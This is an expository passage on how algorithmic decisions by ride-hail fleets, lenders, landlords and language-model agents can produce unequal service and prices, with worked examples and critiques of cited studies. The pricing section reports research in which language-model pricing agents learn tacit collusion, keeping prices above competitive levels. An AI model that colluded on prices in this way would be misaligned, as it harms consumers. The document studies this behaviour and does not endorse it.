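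Making one company fairer can make the overall outcome less fair. In one of Gradwohl and colleagues' examples, the first lender serves both groups and the second serves only group 1. The first lender approves every good borrower from group 0 but refuses some from group 1. Those borrowers can go to the second lender, which never makes a mistake, so every good borrower gets a loan. If a regulator orders the first lender to equalize these refusal rates, it may do so by refusing some good borrowers from group 0, who have nowhere else to go. A fleet could comply with a similar order by withdrawing cars from the one district where it has no competitor.

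Gradwohl and colleagues tested how often fairness adjustments backfire, using about 890,000 loans from 2007 to 2015 on the peer-to-peer platform Lending Club. The public data lack demographic information, so they compared borrowers with and without a mortgage. They trained simple classifiers to predict repayment, adjusted each one with standard fairness software, and ran every setup 500 times. With 300 training examples and two lenders serving everyone, the adjustment widened the joint gap in nearly four-fifths of runs. With 100,000 examples, it widened the gap in 30.0, 15.6 or 17.4 percent of runs, depending on how the two lenders' methods and training data differed. When one lender served only mortgage holders, the share of runs with a wider gap fell from about 56 percent with the smallest training set to zero with the largest.

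The gaps could be very small. Gradwohl and colleagues highlight a run in which the adjustment reduced both lenders' own gaps but raised the joint gap from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. The experiments are good evidence that the effect occurs in ordinary data. They give little reason to expect large harm from fairness adjustments, which did not widen the joint gap in most runs with the largest training sets.

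### What makes refusals coincide

The 16-point gap requires refusals to coincide more often in one district than in the other. Gradwohl and colleagues explain how this could happen in lending. Two lenders each have enough of their own data on one group to build their own classifiers for it, but too little on the other group, so both buy the same classifier from a vendor. When that classifier wrongly rejects someone, both lenders turn that person down.

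Fleets could get into the same position. Downtown, each company can forecast demand from its own trips, but in a district where it has made few, it may buy the same forecast as its competitors, or rely on the same street map, crime-based risk score or general-purpose AI model. If the map marks the entrance to a housing estate as a private road, every fleet that uses it will refuse the same addresses day after day. Poor service could also deepen this dependence, because companies have the fewest records where they have served the fewest riders. This is an inference from lending, and testing it would require matched records from several fleets.

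Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar data or models. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) gives one reason this happens, which is that few decision-makers can afford to build their own. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that convergence on one algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if that algorithm is the more accurate choice for each user alone. Their theorem does not address gaps between groups. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which is closer to the fleet problem, ran tests on standard fairness datasets and found that sharing training data reliably made the same people more likely to get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Sharing a large base model had mixed effects, which depended on how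 each user adapted it.

The best field evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all screened candidates through one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and the vendor can reuse their results for 330 days when they apply elsewhere. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, more than chance would produce. If the rejections were independent, ten applications would be enough to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, but in the paper's simulation it took 25. The paper also analyzes an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, where the rate of universal rejection was very close to what independent decisions would produce.

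The same records show how population-level measures can hide disparities. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. A citywide average could hide a badly served district in the same way, so an auditor needs to check both the city as a whole and each district.

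Models from different companies can also agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to give similar answers even when they are wrong. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models from ten providers to choose between pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. Across groups defined by race, gender and age, the share after post-training ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent, mainly because post-training made the models less likely to choose older applicants.

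Much of that agreement was probably legitimate, however, because the post-trained models were better at matching skills and experience to the job. Fleets may likewise refuse the same street because it is flooded, so the formula counts only requests that a company could have served.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion. It considers the stronger objection to be that a single algorithm uses less information than several different ones would. Arithmetic partly supports this doubt. If two fleets each fail to serve 20 percent of requests by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, 4 percent of requests go unserved. If both switched to a shared map that caused mistakes on only 3 percent, fewer people would go without a ride, although the same people would miss out every time. Sharing is most harmful when the shared component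 is no better than what it replaced, or when it is much worse in one district.

### The Santander credit simulation

In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) simulated what they call a redlining-like pattern in credit. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, but the simulation uses synthetic data and is unrelated to the bank's actual lending. Whether the result shows that many agents together create discrimination depends on the simulation's design.

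The simulation has 200 components that approve or refuse applicants from two groups. Both groups are equally creditworthy, but one is "thin-file", meaning that its members have sparse credit records. The components therefore estimate its creditworthiness less precisely, with noise of 0.65 instead of 0.30. Each component computes a cautious score,

$$\text{score} = \text{estimated creditworthiness} - \lambda \times \text{uncertainty}$$

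and approves anyone above a threshold. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly it penalizes uncertainty. At its average starting value of 0.3, the penalty is about 0.20 for a thin-file applicant and 0.09 for anyone else. The penalty then grows over 400 steps, supposedly as the components respond to a common signal about loan losses.

A component passes the local check if it treats two applicants with the same cautious score alike. Every component passed every time, but the difference in approval rates between the groups, averaged over 20 runs, rose from 0.05 to 0.41, about eight times the researchers' limit of 0.05. In a second version, a monitor tracked the joint approval gap. Whenever the gap exceeded the limit, the system reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 0.052.

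The simulation shows that a weak local check can guarantee very little. A fleet could have the same problem if its program subtracted a larger safety margin from less certain demand forecasts. Districts with few past trips would have the least certain forecasts and lose the most cars, even if their true demand was the same as elsewhere. The program would still treat districts with equal adjusted forecasts equally.

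But interaction among the 200 components plays almost no part in the result. In the published settings, $\lambda$ rises by random steps that the researchers chose in advance. They also built in the groups' difference in measurement error, and a single component with a rising penalty would produce the same kind of gap. An auditor could catch this gap by comparing approval rates by group at any one component, but the same check at one of Gradwohl and colleagues' lenders would miss the gap there. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that their components are simple rules rather than language models, that the monitor sees the gap directly and without delay, and that the effect sizes won't carry over to real lending. An ideal controller can achieve 0.052 in this model, but that figure isn't a forecast for a bank or a city.

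### Groups of language-model agents

Unlike the Santander components, agents built on language models can influence one another by exchanging messages. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had groups of three models debate for up to five rounds. The groups predicted either whether a person earned over $50,000, using 488 records from a US income dataset, or whether a German bank customer was a high credit risk, using 763 records. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the models' performance on men and on women, and compared each of 20 groups with its members working alone.

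When GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo worked alone, their gaps in accuracy between men and women were 0.109, 0.108 and 0.115. When the three debated, their joint gap was 0.133 or 0.136, depending on the debate format. Another trio had individual gaps between 0.095 and 0.109, but its joint gaps were lower, at 0.092 and 0.077. Across all groups, debate usually reduced bias slightly. The median change in the accuracy gap was a 3 percent decrease on the income data and an 8 percent decrease on the credit data. At the 95th percentile of changes, though, the gap grew by 38 and 45 percent, and at the 99th it more than doubled.

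Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer a group's bias from its members' biases. The direction of the change was hard to predict, but some of the variation may be noise. With 488 people, classifying fewer than ten differently can move the gap from 0.109 to 0.133. Percentage changes also look large when the starting gap is close to zero.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents predict which students would pass a course, after covertly instructing some of them to favor male or female students in borderline cases. Their measure adds how much predictions improved for the favored group to how much they worsened for the other, compared with an unbiased run. In the fullest setup, one agent explained patterns in the data, another agent and a conventional statistical model each made a prediction,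 and a third agent judged any disagreement.

For Gemini 3 on the mathematics data, biasing the three agents one at a time in favor of female students produced shifts of 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, or 0.188 in total. Biasing all three at once produced a shift of 0.366. In this setup, the joint effect exceeded the sum for only two of the five models, although the paper's abstract presents such amplification as a general finding. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the separate shifts total 0.184 and the joint shift was 0.090. A fleet operator may find the result for the statistical model more useful. When only the predicting agent had biased instructions, adding the statistical model and the judge cut the shift by an average of 74 percent. For Gemini 3, much of that protection disappeared when the judge was biased too, because the judge settled the disagreements that the independent statistical model had exposed.

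*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 agents, each with an arbitrary label, A or B, that learned from one another's opinions and decided whom to trust. Without any bias, the population still split into two hostile camps, but the camps were unrelated to the labels. When some or all of the agents overestimated how far they agreed with members of their own group, either trust alone or both trust and opinions followed the labels, depending on how strong and how common the bias was. In one comparison, a moderate bias in every agent gave a correlation of about 0.6 between label and opinion, while a bias twice as strong in half the agents gave only 0.03, although trust still followed the labels. Testing each agent separately would reveal its bias but not which of these outcomes to expect.

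The last two experiments both started with group bias, so they show only how interaction changes existing bias. Caticha and colleagues cite work by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which repeated exchanges between language models produced a collective bias absent from the individual models, though that bias concerned naming conventions rather than people. For now, these findings are most relevant to a company that lets several language-model agents jointly decide on prices, positions or service areas, and they have little bearing on independent fleets whose software never communicates.

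### When another company narrows the gap

Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad found in *Systemic Fairness* (2023) that adding a second lender made lending fairer overall, which seems to contradict Gradwohl and colleagues. They simulated 1,000 people applying for loans over 50 rounds and gave the protected group a lower average probability of repaying. A lone lender with a strict threshold approved fewer good borrowers from that group. With a second lender, the gap between groups across both lenders was smaller than either lender's gap would have been alone, because some people refused by one lender could borrow from the other.

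The results differ mostly because the studies start from different conditions. Gradwohl and colleagues start with lenders that have no gap, so a competitor can only leave the joint gap at zero or create one. Ray and colleagues start with lenders that already have a gap, so it can also shrink. The same arithmetic covers both cases. The table shows the share of good requests that go unserved when a second, similar company joins the first.

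| Each company refuses (downtown, district) | Where the two companies' refusals coincide | Unserved by both (downtown, district) | Gap with one company, then two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20% | Nowhere (independent) | 4%, 4% | 0, then 0 points |
| 20%, 20% | Completely in the district | 4%, 20% | 0, then 16 points |
| 10%, 30% | Nowhere (independent) | 1%, 9% | 20, then 8 points |
| 10%, 30% | Completely in both places | 10%, 30% | 20, then 20 points |
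| 10%, 30% | Completely in the district | 1%, 30% | 20, then 29 points |

A second company narrows the gap in the third row because it makes different mistakes from the first. It widens the gap in the last row because only downtown residents get a real second chance, and the result would be the same if the second company didn't serve the district at all. Even in the third row, the gap narrows only when measured in percentage points. It falls from 20 points to 8, but district residents were three times as likely as downtown residents to go unserved and are now nine times as likely. If both companies accepted only a small share of requests, even independent refusals could widen the gap in points, as in the example of the residents with 10 and 20 percent chances.

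In a larger simulation by Ray and colleagues, with 20 lenders and 100,000 people, the benefit depended on whether people reached those extra companies. When everyone applied to all 20, most good borrowers found a loan and the gap between groups was small. The gap widened when members of the protected group applied to only three lenders chosen at random, and narrowed again when they chose their three from the more lenient half. Application costs can keep people from trying more lenders. Riders might face similar barriers, such as a second app that requires a credit card or a service area that ends a few streets away.

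The comparison with lending also fails in one respect, because a new fleet may take riders and drivers from the first and so lengthen pickups for both, as in the earlier example of split fleets. A new lender in these models brings its own money and doesn't make the first lender any worse at lending. Drivers who work for both apps can limit the loss, but if they avoid the district on one app, they will probably avoid it on the other. A second fleet is most likely to help if it adds cars, covers the whole district and uses different information from the first to decide where to send its cars.

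## How pricing algorithms affect who gets served

A fare can deter people from riding even when no one refuses them service. The worked examples so far have left these people out because fares were the same everywhere.

Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two districts want a ride this hour, and that the most they would pay ranges evenly from zero up to a ceiling $v$. The share who accept a fare $p$ is then

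$$s(p) = 1 - \frac{p}{v}$$

Suppose the most anyone will pay for a ride is $40 downtown and $25 in a poorer district, and people's limits are spread evenly between zero and those amounts. At a fare of $15, 62.5 percent of people downtown accept, compared with 40 percent in the poorer district. If the fare in the poorer district is a third higher, at $20, only 20 percent of people there accept.

### Three ways a fare can rise

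The pricing program may raise the fare because cars are scarce, which is called surge pricing. Suppose the poorer district has enough cars for 200 rides an hour. At $15, 400 people request a ride and half go without. At $20, 200 people request a ride and all of them get one. Access is 20 percent in both cases, but the higher fare raises the completion rate from 50 to 100 percent, so the shortage disappears from the company's records. Surge pricing can also help if the company passes the extra money on to drivers, who may then come to the district.

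A company may instead set each district's fare according to what customers there will pay. If each ride costs the company $10 and it has no competitor, its most profitable fare is halfway between $10 and the most any customer in the district would pay. That gives $25 downtown and $17.50 in the poorer district. If it had to charge the same fare in both, it would choose about $20.40. Setting fares separately raises access in the poorer district from 18 to 30 percent and lowers it downtown from 49 to 37.5 percent. But willingness to pay depends on people's alternatives as well as their income. If the poorer district has no buses and its residents would pay up to $45 to get to work, the most profitable fare there is $27.50, which is higher than the downtown fare.

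Prices can also rise everywhere if competing companies' pricing programs learn not to undercut each other. This can happen without a shortage of cars or any information about customers. Surge pricing needs only local counts of cars and requests. Only prices fitted to the customer require information about the customer, and location alone may be enough.

### Chicago's ride-hail fares

Chicago requires ride-hail companies to disclose their fares. Block Club Chicago (2020) reported that Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan of George Washington University used these records to study more than 100 million trips taken since November 2018. About 68 million trips remained after they removed shared rides and incomplete records.

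The records contain nothing about the riders, so Pandey and Caliskan compared census tracts, areas of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people. They calculated the average fare per mile for trips starting in each tract and for trips ending there. They then divided the tracts at some level of a demographic trait, such as 20 percent non-white, and calculated

$$d = \frac{\text{mean fare below the cutoff} - \text{mean fare above it}}{\text{standard deviation of fares}}$$

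They repeated this at each level of the trait and combined the results, giving the more precise ones more weight.

Fares per mile were 0.32 standard deviations higher where more residents were non-white, 0.28 higher where more were poor, 0.69 higher where residents were younger and 0.24 higher where they were more educated. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Fares were not significantly associated with the share of immigrants. Taxi fares over the same period were not significantly associated with the demographics of the tract where the trip began.

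High demand can explain the higher fares in young and educated tracts, but not in non-white and poor tracts, which had fewer trips. Trips there took longer per mile, which would raise fares. Pandey and Caliskan also suspected that drivers were avoiding these tracts and that the resulting shortage caused surge pricing. This is plausible, since Carnegie Mellon University reports that Black riders in Chicago wait longer because of where they live, even when drivers treat everyone equally. But the city publishes data only on completed rides, not on failed requests or idle cars, so Pandey and Caliskan couldn't test this.

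Uber replied that the study showed a correlation and might have overlooked land use, trip purpose and time of day. Lyft told Salon (2020) that the analysis was "deeply flawed", that it used no demographic data on actual riders, and that race plays no part in its pricing. Lyft's last point would rebut a claim of intentional discrimination (disparate treatment), but Pandey and Caliskan had described an unintentional disparate impact.

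They also told Block Club Chicago that their findings "cannot provide direct insights on causality". But in an interview for *Rideshare Users Pay More in Low-Income and Minority Neighborhoods* (Steinhardt, 2020), Caliskan attributed the result to societal bias that the pricing algorithm had absorbed. The data don't establish that, because a fixed formula based on distance, time and local shortages could produce the same pattern without learning anything.

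Fare per mile can also be misleading because it varies with trip length. If every ride costs $3 plus $1.50 a mile, a two-mile trip costs $3 a mile and a ten-mile trip costs $1.80. A district where people take short rides will look expensive even though everyone pays by the same formula. An auditor should therefore compare trips of similar length, duration and time of day.

### From neighborhoods to riders

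Even a well-measured price difference between neighborhoods isn't enough to calculate how much more Black riders pay than white riders. Suppose rides cost $2.00 a mile in a tract where 20 percent of residents are Black and $2.50 in one where 80 percent are. If both tracts produce the same number of rides and riders have the same racial makeup as residents, Black riders pay an average of $2.40 a mile and white riders $2.10. That gap is 30 cents, compared with 50 cents between the tracts. If white visitors and newcomers take half the rides in the second tract, the gap between Black and white riders falls to about 16 cents.

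Averages could also hide a larger gap. A tract average wouldn't reveal whether a company charged two neighbors different fares for the same trip, and it leaves out the fares that people saw and declined, which are probably higher than the ones they accepted. To study individual riders, an auditor would need every fare the app quoted them, including those that didn't lead to a ride.

In a later study of Chicago's fares, *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to copy the pricing program. They trained a model on about 81 million ride-hail trips from January 2023 onward to predict a trip's fare from its distance, duration, starting time, and pickup and drop-off locations. They then used the model to estimate what each of 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost by ride-hail.

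The model's 95 percent confidence interval for the ride-hail fare lay entirely below the taxi fare for about 15 percent of the taxi trips and entirely above it for under 1 percent. Liu and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that ride-hail companies charge more than taxis. But for the remaining 84 percent of trips, the interval included the taxi fare, so the results don't show which was cheaper. The model explained 70 percent of the variation in fares, with a typical error of $5.35, which is large for a city ride. The comparison also left out taxes, tolls and service fees, and the paper states the hypothesis behind its main test in two contradictory ways.

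The results don't contradict Pandey and Caliskan, because Liu and colleagues didn't compare fares by neighborhood demographics. Ride-hailing could be cheaper than taxis on average and still cost relatively more in Black neighborhoods. A copy of the program trained on pickup locations would reproduce any local surcharge without showing whether traffic, a shortage of drivers or something else had caused it.

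### How competing programs keep prices high

Companies normally compete by undercutting each other. A company may hold back if it expects its rivals to respond with low prices of their own. Let $\pi_H$ be its profit per period when everyone keeps prices high, $\pi_C$ its profit in the period when it alone cuts, and $\pi_N$ its profit once everyone competes. If a cut would end high prices for good, it doesn't pay as long as

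$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_C - \pi_H}{\pi_C - \pi_N}$$

where $\delta$ is the value the company places on a unit of profit next period relative to one now. In a simulated market with four sellers, Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives profits of 0.20 at the monopoly price, 0.34 for a seller that cuts its price sharply, and 0.08 under competition. That cut is therefore unprofitable if $\delta$ is at least about 0.54. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that high prices are harder to sustain when some sellers are less patient than others, because the impatient ones gain more from cutting.

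Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without any seller proposing it to another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each possible price. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones.

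Other learning programs behave differently. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard learning programs against one another in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended near the competitive price. But pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 periods to get there, which would take more than a year for a fleet that changed its fares every minute. Riders also care which car is closest, so the cheapest fleet wouldn't win every customer, and price competition between fleets would probably be weaker than in this market.

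Programs built on language models need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of language-model agents to maximize long-term profit, without suggesting that they cooperate. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. When the researchers inserted text expressing concern about price wars into an agent's written reasoning, the agent set higher prices, so this concern was at least part of the cause of the high prices. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

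The information a pricing agent receives can affect its prices more than the choice of model does. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that received only occasional summaries of their own profits drifted toward the competitive price. Of the single changes, hiding rivals' prices and replacing full histories with summaries had the largest effects, though results varied widely between runs. An auditor therefore needs to know what data a fleet's pricing agent receives, as well as its model and instructions.

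Lee tested whether prices stay high when sellers use different models. Four agents, each using the cheapest model from a different provider, set prices for 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table covers the last 50 periods and shows profit as a share of the gain from moving from competition to monopoly.

| Models used by the four sellers | Share of the monopoly gain | Average price | Runs with stable prices (of 20) |
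|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The market with one agent from each model was the most competitive relative to its single-model counterparts, but the difference was not statistically significant after Lee's correction for testing seven mixtures. Low profit didn't always mean low prices, because GPT agents often priced so far above the monopoly level that they lost most of their customers.

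High prices also reduce access in Lee's market. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from 1.7 percent at the competitive price to 23.7 percent at the monopoly price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stuck at the agents' opening price of 3.00. By Lee's demand formula, about 93 percent of customers would buy nothing at that price. A fleet of agents could make the same mistake and exclude nearly everyone without profiting from it.

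All of these results come from simulated markets. Lee also cites field evidence from Assad and colleagues, who studied German gas stations. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

### When high prices become unequal

High prices are discriminatory only when one group bears more of the burden, either because prices rise more for that group or because the same rise prices out more of its members. None of the pricing experiments above includes districts or demographic groups, so they can't show that this happens.

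In the simple demand model above, a fare increase of $\Delta p$ reduces access by

$$\frac{\Delta p}{v}$$

If fares rise from $12 to $18 in both districts, access falls by 15 percentage points downtown and 24 in the poorer district. The gap between them grows from 18 to 27 points even though everyone pays the same fare. People who treat income as an ordinary cause of low demand won't call this discrimination.

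Fares could also rise more in some districts than in others. If two fleets with similar pricing agents serve a mostly Black district and five fleets compete downtown, fares may rise only in the Black district. The German gas stations make this plausible, since margins there depended on the pricing software both local competitors used.

### Rent software as a test

Housing provides a rare field test of whether pricing algorithms burden some groups more than others. In 2024, the US Justice Department filed an antitrust complaint against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to competing landlords. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, 2026) cites a study by Calder-Wang and Kim, who estimated that average rents are about 4 percent higher in a market where all landlords use such software. Ranade examined whether rents grew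 faster in Black and Hispanic neighborhoods where landlords linked to the complaint owned more apartments.

Ranade used property filings to calculate $C$, the number of apartments in a census tract owned by five large landlords divided by the tract's occupied rental homes. Rent growth was the change in Zillow's rent index between 2019 and 2023. The main regression covered 583 tracts in ten metropolitan areas and compared tracts within the same area:

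$$\text{rent growth} = b_1 \ln(1+C) + b_2 M + b_3 M\ln(1+C) + \text{controls}$$

Here $M$ is 1 if Black and Hispanic residents make up more than half of the tract and 0 otherwise. The estimate of $b_1$ was −0.034, so in tracts without such a majority, rents grew more slowly where the five landlords owned more. The estimate of $b_3$ was 0.059, which makes the relationship slightly positive in majority-minority tracts. A difference at least this large would arise by chance 3.9 percent of the time.

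Ranade overstates the result by describing it as 5.9 percentage points more rent growth in majority-minority tracts with many of these apartments. The figure is a difference in slopes for a one-unit increase in $\ln(1+C)$, which would take $C$ from zero to about 1.7, more apartments than the tract has occupied rental homes. If the landlords' share doubled from 20 to 40 percent, rent growth would rise by about 0.9 points more in majority-minority tracts than in other tracts.

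The evidence is also fragile. Only 44 of the 583 tracts were majority-minority. The result was not statistically significant when Ranade set the cutoff at 40 or 60 percent instead of 50, although it was significant when Ranade used minority share as a continuous measure. Many neighboring tracts have almost the same rent figure because they share a postal code, so they aren't independent observations.

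A bigger problem is that $C$ measures ownership, not use of the software. The five landlords may differ from others in the age, quality or location of their buildings. If they were already using the software in 2019, it would have affected rents at both the start and end of the period, so its effect might not appear as growth. Across all tracts in the same metropolitan area, rents grew more slowly where these landlords owned more, which is hard to reconcile with the software simply driving rents up.

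The study's choice of years, 2019 and 2023, may matter too. Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, notes some evidence that pricing software makes rents more responsive to the market, which can lower them in a downturn. Rents rose sharply between 2019 and 2023, so comparing those years can't show whether tenants gain when the market falls. The study gives a reason to look for an unequal burden, but it doesn't establish that pricing software caused one.

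### Location prices in online retail

Online stores have varied prices by location for years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2012 that the office-supply chain Staples changed its online prices based on a shopper's inferred location and distance from competitors' stores. A 2015 analysis, mentioned by Block Club Chicago, found that The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, charged more in areas with more Asian Americans.

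Where shops are farther from Black neighborhoods, as in the New York study described earlier, a rule that gives discounts near competing stores could give Black residents fewer discounts because of an older gap in service, even though the rule doesn't mention race. Both pricing cases are good evidence that companies can price by location, but they are more than a decade old, so they provide little evidence of how common the practice is now.

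### Could an anonymous AI buyer avoid the problem?

*Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that AI shopping agents could end price discrimination by hiding who the customer is. An agent could use its own account, pay with a single-use card and send the purchase to a parcel locker. The seller would then have no name, purchase history or home address from which to infer race or income, and would have to treat all such buyers alike.

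Anonymity could work for a download or a small parcel, but a ride company has to know the pickup point and destination. Grocery delivery also requires an address, and even delivery to a locker reveals roughly where the buyer is. Mukherjee and Chang concede in a footnote that a shipping address might defeat the anonymity. Surge pricing doesn't require the customer's identity, and neither did the pricing agents that learned to keep prices high. Anonymity could therefore remove only the part of a fare that a company bases on personal data such as past purchases.

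Sellers may also adapt. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of language-model shopping agents, harming consumers. Mukherjee and Chang expect many retailers to ban the agents, since anonymous customers are worth less to them. Wealthier and more technically skilled people would probably get good agents first, leaving everyone else exposed to personalized prices.

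Mukherjee and Chang also warn that anonymity would destroy the evidence needed to prove discrimination, because a seller that deals only with agents has no record of its customers' race. This would be less of a problem for rides and deliveries, because the address that makes the customer less anonymous also lets an auditor compare prices by neighborhood. However, linking those prices to individual customers would become even harder than it is in Chicago.

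## What to measure, and what ride-hail studies found

Before examining the data, an auditor has to decide what to measure, what to divide it by, how large an area to treat as one place, and which hours to cover. Researchers studying human-driven ride-hailing made these choices differently, which explains much of why some found good service in poor neighborhoods while others found long waits there or worse treatment of Black riders.

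### How one district can pass and fail

In this invented example, 1,000 people in the district and 1,000 people downtown would like a ride on a single weekday. In the district, 800 of them open an app, 500 request a car and 400 get one. Downtown, 950 open an app, 800 request a car and 640 get one. The district has 10,000 residents and 2,000 workers, and downtown has 4,000 residents and 36,000 workers. In the example, the district passes on a measure if its figure is at least 80 percent as good as downtown's. For waiting time, that means a wait no more than 25 percent longer.

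| Measure | District | Downtown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a service area | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Completed rides per request | 80% | 80% | Pass |
| Completed rides per person who opened an app | 50% | 67% | Fail |
| Access | 40% | 64% | Fail |
| Rides per 1,000 residents | 40 | 160 | Fail |
| Rides per 1,000 residents and workers | 33 | 16 | Pass |
| Average wait, all completed rides | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | Pass |
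| Average wait, 8 to 9 a.m. | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | Fail |

As in the earlier example of 100 residents, the completion rate leaves out everyone who gave up before requesting a car. Dividing completed trips by app openings includes the 300 people in the district who closed the app without requesting one, but not the 200 who never opened it. An auditor would have to estimate how many people are in that last group, for example by surveying residents.

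App openings also depend on the service. In February 2024, Lyft guaranteed drivers in its larger markets at least 70 percent of what riders paid each week, after external fees. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, studied about 47 million rides in and around Los Angeles before and after the change. They estimate that drivers worked between 8.6 and 33.3 percent more hours, and that riders opened the app more often as a result. If a company adds cars to a neglected district, openings and rides may therefore rise together, leaving rides per opening flat even though many more people are getting a car. But the extra demand in Los Angeles was concentrated in a few very busy areas, so demand may be slow to rise where residents have stopped trying to get a ride.

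Population is also an awkward denominator. Most people who take a car from downtown work there or are visiting, so dividing by the number of residents makes almost any residential district look neglected. Adding workers to the denominator makes downtown look neglected instead, because most downtown workers commute some other way.

The two rows on waiting describe the same cars on the same day. Few people will wait 19 minutes, so only 20 of the district's 400 rides begin between 8 and 9 a.m., and the worst hour barely affects the daily average. Uber reports an average wait of 3.5 minutes for trips that start in New York's outer boroughs. That average leaves out anyone who saw a long wait and gave up, and it could hide a bad hour in the same way. Uber also counts 65 million trips that "started or ended" in the city's low-income neighborhoods. An auditor would need separate counts of starts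 and ends to calculate relative outflow.

Waits vary with the time of day even in a very large market. *HCRide* (2025) used over a million ride-hail orders from Shenzhen to map average waits in 491 regions during the morning rush, the evening rush and a quieter period around noon. Waits differed between the business district and the suburbs, but they also varied considerably within a single region, both from one period to another and within the same period.

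The unit of area can also hide a gap. Suppose one half of a postal code has 900 rides a day with a 4-minute wait, and the other half has 100 rides with a 15-minute wait. The average wait for the whole postal code is 5.1 minutes. Smaller units would reveal the difference, but if each has only a few rides, a couple of bad days can look like a pattern.

### Where the figures come from

The company's logs are the richest source of data. They can include app openings, quoted fares and waits, requests, cancellations and the positions of idle cars. They can also show whether a request failed because no driver was free, the driver canceled, or the rider got tired of waiting. But they don't cover people who never open the app, and they usually contain no record of a rider's race. Outsiders seldom get the full logs. Li and colleagues, for example, had details of individual rides from Lyft, but only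 market-level data on app openings and requests.

Regulators can require companies to hand over trip records, but the records may be unreliable. Ride-hail companies in California must file annual reports with the state's Public Utilities Commission, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) examined the public versions for September 2019 to August 2020. According to SFCTA's *Reporting Compliance & Integrity*, Lyft's list of individual trips showed 61 million completed rides, while its totals by zip code added up to 111 million. Both listed 5.2 million requests that didn't end in a ride, so Lyft's failure rate was 7.9 percent based on the trip list or 4.5 percent based on the zip code totals.

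SFCTA's *General Characteristics* adds that Lyft reported accepting every request in half of the zip codes where it provided trips. In Sacramento County alone, that would mean 4.2 million requests without one cancellation or failed match. SFCTA considers the figures extremely unlikely to be accurate, but an auditor who took them at face value would conclude that Lyft's service was perfect in half of its zip codes. The public version of Lyft's trip list also lacked dates and times, so nobody could use it to compare service at different hours. Even if such records were complete and accurate, they would cover only what happened once a rider made a request.

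Taxi companies have had to share more data than ride-hail companies, so researchers have developed their own ways to measure the newer services. In *On Ridesharing Competition and Accessibility*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues developed statistical methods to compare supply, demand, prices and waits for Uber, Lyft and taxis in San Francisco and New York. One approach is to use a program to repeatedly query the app for how long a car would take to reach a given point. These queries cover quiet districts as thoroughly as busy ones and don't depend on anyone having ridden there. But they collect only estimated waits, which may differ from actual waits, and they don't show cancellations or how many people wanted a car. In *The geography of ridesharing*, Lam, Liu and Hui partly overcame these limits in New York by linking a very large number of price and wait queries to records of actual taxi, Uber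 and Lyft trips.

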